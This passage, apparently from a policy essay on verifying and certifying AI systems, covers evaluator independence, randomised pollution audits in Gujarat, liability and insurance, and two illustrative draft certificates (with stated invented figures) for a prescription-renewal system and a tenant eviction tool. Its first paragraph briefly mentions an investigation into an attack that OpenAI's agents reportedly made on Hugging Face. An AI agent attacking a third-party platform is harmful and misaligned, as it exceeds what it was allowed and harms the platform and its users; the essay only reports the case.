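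A company can also influence an evaluation without paying a fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes an investigation by the evaluator METR into an attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. A company that can withhold the credits has some power over the investigation, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong.

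The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

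To certify medical or legal AI, an agency could set the acceptable failure rate, assign a verifier from an approved list and pay it from a levy on developers. Doctors or lawyers would write the secret test questions, and a second verifier would retest some systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a similar separation of roles, with one central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

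### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm that the certifier didn't think of. If a patient in Connecticut sues a company for injury, the company may show the court its verification, but only if the harm falls within the scope the state approved. The company loses that right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The verification doesn't count when the state takes action against the company. These limits are sensible, because a certificate about drug interactions is no defence to a complaint about missed chest pain. But liability covers only the harms that patients discover and can prove.

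An insurer can charge more for a system that has no monitoring, and can pay patients when the company couldn't. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and a new kind of failure has none. AI failures may also happen together. If 100 clinics use the same model, one missed interaction could lead to claims from all of them in the same month, while 100 doctors would be less likely to make the same mistake at once. An insurer might exclude such losses, so a certifier should read the policy before counting it as protection.

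### Two draft certificates

The figures in these drafts are invented. The first is for one version of the prescription system and would last for 12 months.

| Clause | Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of renewals are unsafe for adults in Utah who take a listed drug and no more than eight medicines, as long as the warnings about that drug are those of 1 March 2027. | Two physicians, working separately, found no unsafe renewals among 300 that the certifier drew at random within these limits. | Bounded-shift |
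| Code sends every renewal that matches the interaction list to a physician, whatever the model recommends. | Inspection of the code, and a test of every entry. | Handover |
| The system passes on at least 95% of cases of each of five listed kinds, such as a new symptom or conflicting doses, and a physician acts within four hours. | 60 unannounced test cases of each kind, some on Friday evenings. The system passed on all of them, and a physician met the time limit in each. | Handover |
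| The company acts on each warning in a named bulletin within two days, then contacts patients who have recently renewed the drug. | Dated records of past warnings, and an unannounced drill. | Oversight |
| Physicians review 300 unusual and 200 other renewals a month, and the company reports serious harm to the state within three days. | Review records, and planted errors that measure how many the physicians catch. | Oversight |
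| The certifier makes no statement about how the system handles dangers that nobody has reported, or other kinds of unfamiliar case. | No adequate evidence exists. | None; it withholds the performance claim |
| The certificate ends if the company changes the model or its instructions. Additions to the interaction list need only a short retest. | A monthly comparison of the software's fingerprint. | Condition on the bounded-shift and handover claims |

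Suppose one renewal in 1,000 involves apixaban with the supplement, and the service handles 10,000 renewals a month. In the two days the company has to act, the system would renew the drug for less than one such patient on average. If the company waited for an annual retest, on average six months away, the number would be about 60. Until someone publishes the danger, these patients' only protection under the certificate is physicians' reviews and reports of bleeding, as the sixth clause states.

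The second certificate is for the finished tenant tool, in eviction suits over unpaid rent in California.

| Clause | Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| The tool gives the correct last day to file an answer for any date of service, under the statutes in its library on 1 March 2027. | Inspection of the code that counts the days, and comparison with dates that lawyers worked out, including court holidays. | Bounded-shift |
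| In fewer than 3% of cases under those statutes, the draft leaves out a defence that the tenant's facts clearly support. | 100 volunteers told secret stories in their own words. Two tenancy lawyers found no clear defence missing from any draft. | Bounded-shift |
| When a case turns on a listed open question, the tool keeps the defence in the draft and reaches a lawyer at least two court days before the deadline, at least 95% of the time. | 60 unannounced test cases. The tool did both in all of them. | Handover |
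| A named law firm updates the library before each amendment takes effect. If it hasn't confirmed the update, the tool stops giving deadlines and refers tenants to the firm. | Records of past amendments, and a drill with an invented act. | Oversight, and handover if the update is late |
| The firm checks a monthly sample of drafts, contacts tenants who received wrong advice and carries insurance for their losses. | Review records, test calls to the firm and the insurance policy. | Oversight |
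| The certifier makes no statement about legal questions outside the list, or about new arguments from a landlord's lawyer. | No adequate evidence exists. | None; it withholds the performance claim |

Like the first certificate, this one would end when the company changed the model or its instructions. If California changed the deadline again, the first two clauses would not cover suits under the new rule until the certifier retested the tool. Until then, tenants would depend on the firm's update. If the firm missed it, the tool would refuse to give a deadline, which is inconvenient for a tenant with a few days to reply but safer than giving the old deadline. Tenant C, whose notice was posted before a new act took effect and arrived after it, would benefit from the third clause only if somebody had already added the effect of posting to the list.
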